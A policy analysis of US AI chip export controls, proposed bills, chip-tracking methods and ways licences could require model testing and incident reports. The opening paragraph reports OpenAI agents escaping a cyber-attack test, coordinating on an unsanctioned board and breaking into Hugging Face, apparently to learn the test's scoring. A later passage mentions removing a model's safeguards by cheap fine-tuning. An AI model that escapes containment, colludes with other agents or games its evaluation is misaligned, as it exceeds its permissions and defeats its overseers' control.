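India's bomb test led nuclear suppliers to ask more of their customers. AI had a smaller shock in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, could attack computer systems. The agents got out of the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test's scoring worked.

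Some authorities have responded to the attack. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that poor safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. Reuters reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

No chip rule since July appears to respond to the break-in. BIS mentions cyber-espionage in its November rule on rented computing, but the rule restricts only which customers may rent. OpenAI could repeat the test in a Malaysian data centre, because American companies can still get chips there without a licence. Commerce mentioned no duty to report such accidents when it announced the Qatar deal on 23 November.

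The Megaspeed affair had a much greater effect on chip policy. BIS published its rule within days of Jensen Huang's resignation, and Congress is still investigating. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Both parties treated the affair as a matter of national security. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to know how Huang had spent years raising profits by putting that security at risk.

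The break-in is an imperfect test, since the developer was American and a condition on foreign buyers would not have prevented it. An accident with a model trained on exported chips would put much more pressure on BIS. Commerce's dealings with Anthropic in June, which ended with promises on safeguards and misuse reporting, show that officials will turn to export law within days if a model alarms them. The first sign that an accident had changed chip policy would probably be small, such as a licence that defines a reportable "incident" to include a model's behaviour as well as a missing server.

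### Duties a licence could copy

BIS has copied domestic standards into export terms before. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, trusted buyers' data centres had to meet the security standard for sensitive US government cloud systems. If American developers had a legal duty to test their models, BIS could make testing an export condition too.

The United States briefly had something close to such a duty. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required the largest developers to give the government, among other things, notice of frontier training runs and the results of safety tests (Belfield, 2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. BIS wrote the Diffusion Rule while the order was still in force, but did not ask foreign buyers for test results.

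The most detailed federal proposal is the draft Great American AI Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published in June 2026. It would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). BIS could ask a large chip buyer for the same audit by the same auditors.

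The draft has opponents on several sides. It would override state laws on AI development for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). That would probably suspend California's 2025 law requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

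The European Union already requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to examine the models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. But no EU government licenses Nvidia's exports, and the duties apply only when a developer offers a model in Europe, so they would not cover a Saudi model sold only in Riyadh.

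The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could still use the European rules by accepting a test report written for Brussels as proof that a buyer has met a licence condition. The Trump administration has treated foreign AI rules mainly as obstacles to American exports, so this would be a real change of policy.

### What Congress is considering

Congress passes a defence authorisation bill nearly every year, so members try to attach other measures to it. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House has passed its version of the 2027 bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee has passed its own. In July, the Senate's negotiators put three chip bills into a proposed package of amendments, according to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. The committee votes in the table come from American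 Compass, a conservative policy group that wants House leaders to keep all three bills in the final text.

| Bill | Main content | Status in early December 2026 | Safety terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bars the most powerful chips from China and gives Congress notice of other sales there | House committee, 42–2; in the proposed Senate package | None known |
| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to detect whether exported chips have reached barred places | House committee, 42–0; in the proposed Senate package | None known |
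| MATCH Act | Presses allies to match US controls on chipmaking equipment | House committee, 36–8; in the proposed Senate package | None known |
| GAIN AI Act | Gives American chip buyers priority over foreign ones | Passed the Senate in October 2025, then dropped from the final 2026 defence bill | None known |
| Great American AI Act | Audits leading developers and overrides some state laws | Draft | Yes, for American developers |
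| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Outlaws superintelligent AI and pauses advanced development | Introduced in September 2026 | Yes, on developing AI |

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) shows what the sponsors want officials to check. Before licensing a chip sale to China, BIS would have to certify to Congress that:

- the buyer will not support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities;
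- American buyers and the defence industry will not go short of chips;
- the United States will keep its lead in installed computing power;
- the sale will not harm national security.

None of these four certifications requires anyone to test the buyer's models for dangerous capabilities. Adding a fifth that did would take only a few lines. The bill would also terminate existing licences for China and require BIS to send Congress a copy of each proposed new one, with all its conditions, at least 30 days before approving it. Lawmakers could then see whether the confidential terms of China licences included anything on safety, but they still couldn't see the terms of Gulf licences.

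BIS could still license the H200, which falls below the bill's performance limit and came out before 2026. But the bill sets a much lower limit for chips first sold after 1 January 2026, so China would gradually be confined to old models. Chinese buyers would then have little reason to accept new conditions.

The sponsors' stated aims explain why the bills take this form. Senator Jim Banks says in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the winner of the AI race with China will determine "the future of global military superiority". The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes its chairman, Brian Mast, on keeping chips away from the Chinese military. The findings of the MATCH Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), begin with AI's effect on military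 affairs.

Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigns for AI safeguards, but its president, Brad Carson, also supported AI OVERWATCH as a national security measure, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. Like other safety advocates, the group may see strong chip controls as a necessary first step. Still, the bill had support from both parties, and a supporter interested in safety could have tried to add a testing requirement.

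The three bills may fail, as the GAIN AI Act did. That act would have made chipmakers fill outstanding American orders first and barred them from offering better prices abroad, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Negotiators removed it from the final defence bill after the White House reportedly resisted it. BIS later put a similar protection for American buyers into its H200 rule.

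Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three current bills for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Negotiators expect to release the final text this month.

Democrats won the midterms and will take control of Congress in January. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes demands for tougher controls from both parties, so the new majority will probably keep pressing for action on smuggling. Its members are less likely to agree on safety. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people, as well as systems with listed "precursor" traits. According to the magazine Reason, Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI,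 was a priority for the next Congress. BIS could enforce such a ban abroad by blocking chip sales to anyone building the banned AI. But Trump can veto either ban, and a testing requirement added to the next defence bill has a better chance of becoming law.

### What a chip can reveal about its use

The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to choose a method for detecting diversion within a year of enactment. The method would have to provide "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone to a barred destination (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Commerce could choose inspections, company declarations or signals from the chips. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the bill would cost the government about $12 million through 2031 (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026).

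The timing of the signals shows how far away a chip could be. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which returns a reply signed with a secret key that only that chip holds. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets the reply within five milliseconds of sending the message, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away. The nearest part of China is about 1,900 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 19 milliseconds. A smuggler cannot make a distant chip seem closer, because a reply can be delayed but not sped up.

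A slow reply from a chip to a server is weak evidence that the chip is far away, since network congestion can also cause delay. A fast reply gives only a rough location, so one received in Kuala Lumpur would not show whether the chip was in Malaysia or Singapore.

rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, considers two ways to cheat. A smuggler can take chips offline, but their silence would tell BIS where to look. Faking the replies would probably mean extracting the secret key from every chip, which might be practical only for a government.

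The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

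Inspections also have weaknesses. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which could give a dishonest operator time to move things before inspectors arrive. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, defendants in one smuggling case allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another.

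An exporter might want to know more than where its chips are, and none of the methods that track chips can show whether a model is safe.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Timed signals | The chip is within a certain distance of a server | Who is using it, and for what |
| Site inspection | The chips are present and nobody has tampered with them | What ran on them last month |
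| Usage log kept by the chip | How much computing a job took | What the resulting model can do |
| Built-in limit or expiring key | No large job runs without permission | Whether smaller jobs are dangerous |
| Tests on the model | How the model behaves when tested | Dangers nobody thought to test for, and models the developer has hidden |

The third and fifth methods would be most useful together. If a chip buyer had to submit every large model for testing, an evaluator could use a usage log to find a large training run that the buyer had not mentioned, and would then know to ask for that model.

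Small jobs would escape both the logs and the limits. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards by training it further on as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A company in Riyadh could do that to a downloaded model on a single chip.

Most hardware that could do more than report its location is also unfinished. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose chips that run only approved models and built-in limits on computing, as part of a "pause button" for dangerous training. They concede that many of these hardware changes are not ready for use. They prefer to trigger a pause using computing limits rather than model tests, because tests can miss unknown dangers.

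If Commerce required chips to log how much computing each job used, safety conditions would be easier to introduce later. With only a location signal, BIS would learn more about smuggling but nothing about AI models.

### What governments signed in November

Exporters would find it easier to impose a safety condition if their rivals imposed it too. For example, if Nvidia and Huawei both had to ask Egypt to test its largest models, neither would lose the contract to the other by asking.

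On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign, so the call does not commit either of the governments whose companies compete to sell finished AI chips. But on 15 November the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration, on supply chains and sensitive technology.

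On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. The US government announced up to 300,000 chips for Qatar the same day, so it was clearly willing to make large deals without waiting for a framework.

An understanding between the United States and China would matter most, and China has already endorsed testing in its diplomatic proposals. But the chip controls are themselves a source of conflict. When Trump met Xi Jinping in September, Senate Democrats held a news conference to pressure the president over the talks, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). If Beijing offered safety promises in return for better chips, many in Congress would probably see the offer as a trick.

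The United States and China might more easily reach a narrower agreement on third countries, because neither would have to open its own laboratories. If their bids for Egypt's data centres included the same reporting requirement, that would be better evidence of cooperation than another declaration.

### Three proposals for tying chips to safety

The main proposals differ in how many governments they need and how much they ask of the buyer.

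| Proposal | Who must agree | What the recipient promises | Why an exporter would accept the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe's Chips for Peace | The United States and its democratic allies in the chip supply chain | To regulate frontier AI to a common standard and help keep dangerous systems from non-members | Fewer disasters from abroad, and an offer to poorer countries that can compete with China's |
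| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | To follow an international agency's safeguards and track its advanced chips | No rival can gain by offering developers laxer rules |
| Burga's conditional export controls | BIS, and chip companies that choose to take part | Very little, because the safeguards are in the chip | Companies that add safeguards can sell more chips without a licence |

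Under O'Keefe's plan, developers in member states would test frontier models for specific dangerous capabilities. Models that had them would need safeguards or face limits on their release, and other models would be left to national law. An international organisation would write the standards, which members would put into their own laws. Its experts would inspect members, and members would review one another, as governments already do for rules against money laundering. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to chips and advanced models.

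Poorer members would get benefits in return, such as cash, computing power or subsidised access to models. O'Keefe worries that a country could take the chips and then leave the agreement, and that governments might be lenient with their own leading companies. Leniency is a serious risk in the Gulf, where governments own or sponsor the main AI companies. The plan would also require the United States to pay poorer countries to join, whereas it currently asks chip buyers to invest in America.

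Belfield proposes a four-phase path to safety conditions. Suppliers would first give every advanced chip an identity number and record its owners in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies. In the second phase they would audit the chain of custody, and in the third they would require security features in the chips. They would wait until the fourth phase to refuse large quantities of chips to countries outside an international AI agency. Refusal would work because chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile, and a country could regain access by complying.

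The plan would affect very few products, since Belfield and colleagues estimated that the most advanced AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 chips. But the first three phases deal with custody, and the Chip Security Act would achieve parts of them without any agreement on safety. Governments worried only about smuggling could stop after the third phase. Belfield also described smuggling in 2024 as relatively small, which is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's later estimate. The fourth phase would give excluded countries a further reason to smuggle.

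Belfield expects the whole process to take years or decades. The IAEA, which inspects nuclear facilities, did not have a model agreement for full inspections until the early 1970s, more than a decade after it was founded.

Burga's plan needs the fewest approvals. It would have changed the Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders by cutting each buyer's yearly limit from 1,700 H100s to 200 in countries with a high risk of smuggling, unless the chips had a new "High Security" certificate. To earn one, a chip would have to resist tampering and either let BIS verify its location or perform much worse in prohibited uses and large-scale AI training. Chip companies would pay to prove that these features worked and would report any successful attack on the features.

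In 2016, BIS exempted sensitive data from ordinary export restrictions if the owner encrypted it to a high standard, and cloud companies built services to qualify. A July 2025 U.S. House draft of a chip bill similarly suggests that chip security could allow "larger shipments" to partner countries.

The exemption Burga wanted to amend disappeared when BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule. BIS could achieve the same purpose by exempting certified chips from the licence requirement it imposed on Malaysia and four other countries in November 2026.

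The location feature would still be a security condition. A chip that slowed down during large training runs would be closer to a safety condition because it would limit what the buyer could develop. But it would slow careful and careless developers equally. Burga's plan is therefore the easiest of the three to adopt and the least useful for safety, unless BIS adds a duty to test. Al Ramiah and colleagues' expiring keys could enforce that duty by letting a buyer train large models only while it keeps submitting test results, though buyers seeking independence from Washington would resist.

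### A clause for Humain's licence

BIS can revise a licence at any time, so it need not wait for any of these plans. Humain, the Saudi company approved to buy up to 35,000 GB300s, still needs licences and wants many more chips. BIS could add an invented clause like this one:

> If the buyer uses the licensed chips to train a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^25 operations, it shall test whether the model can help users attack computer systems or make biological or chemical weapons. It shall send the results to CAISI 30 days before releasing the model or selling access to it. It shall also tell CAISI within 15 days if any model running on the chips enters a computer system without permission. Equivalent reports prepared for the European Commission satisfy these duties. The buyer shall place the same duties on any customer that rents more than 5,000 of the chips.

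The EU uses the same threshold to presume that a model poses systemic risk. All 35,000 chips could reach that threshold in about three days, and 5,000 could do so in about three weeks, assuming 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed. The clause would therefore cover any serious attempt to train a large model.

The condition is modest because it does not set a pass mark. Humain could release a model that did badly on the tests, so BIS would not have to defend a judgement that the model was too dangerous to sell. A trade official could easily check whether a report had arrived, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could assess it. If the results were alarming or the tests were obviously weak, BIS could raise this when Humain applied for its next chips.

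The clause would also let American officials learn what a foreign developer's model could do a month before its release. That national security benefit makes the condition easier to justify under export law. Humain might object to giving sensitive information to a government that also promotes its American competitors, so BIS would probably have to promise to keep the results confidential.

Humain could also ask why it must test models when American companies are allowed to decline. Accepting European reports would partly answer this objection, because any developer that sells a large model in Europe has to evaluate it anyway. Humain is unlikely to give up the chips to avoid testing.

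American customers may be a harder problem. Of the 84 megawatts that Humain added in October, 50 are for one American company, enough for about 25,000 chips at the Middle East Institute's rate. Under the same clause, that company would have a duty in Saudi Arabia that it does not have in Texas, and it would have good access to officials in Washington. BIS might well exempt American customers, and the clause would then miss more than half of the new capacity.

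The testing duty would not apply if Humain adapted a downloaded model, because the extra training would use far less than 10^25 operations. Humain could also understate the size of a training run, and BIS would have trouble proving otherwise without usage logs. The duty to report break-ins covers every model on the chips and would apply to an accident like the one at Hugging Face, if someone noticed it.

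Officials who review licence applications can already propose a safety condition. The Department of Energy, for example, can recommend approval with conditions, and its laboratories have expertise in weapons. BIS would then have to keep the condition in the final licence, which it has not always done.

The clause would lapse if Saudi Arabia received the treatment the UAE got in July. To prevent that, BIS could make testing a requirement for joining the list of companies that may import chips without a licence. It could start with G42, whose place on that list expires on 6 April 2027. It could try the clause sooner in the licences due by 17 February for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.
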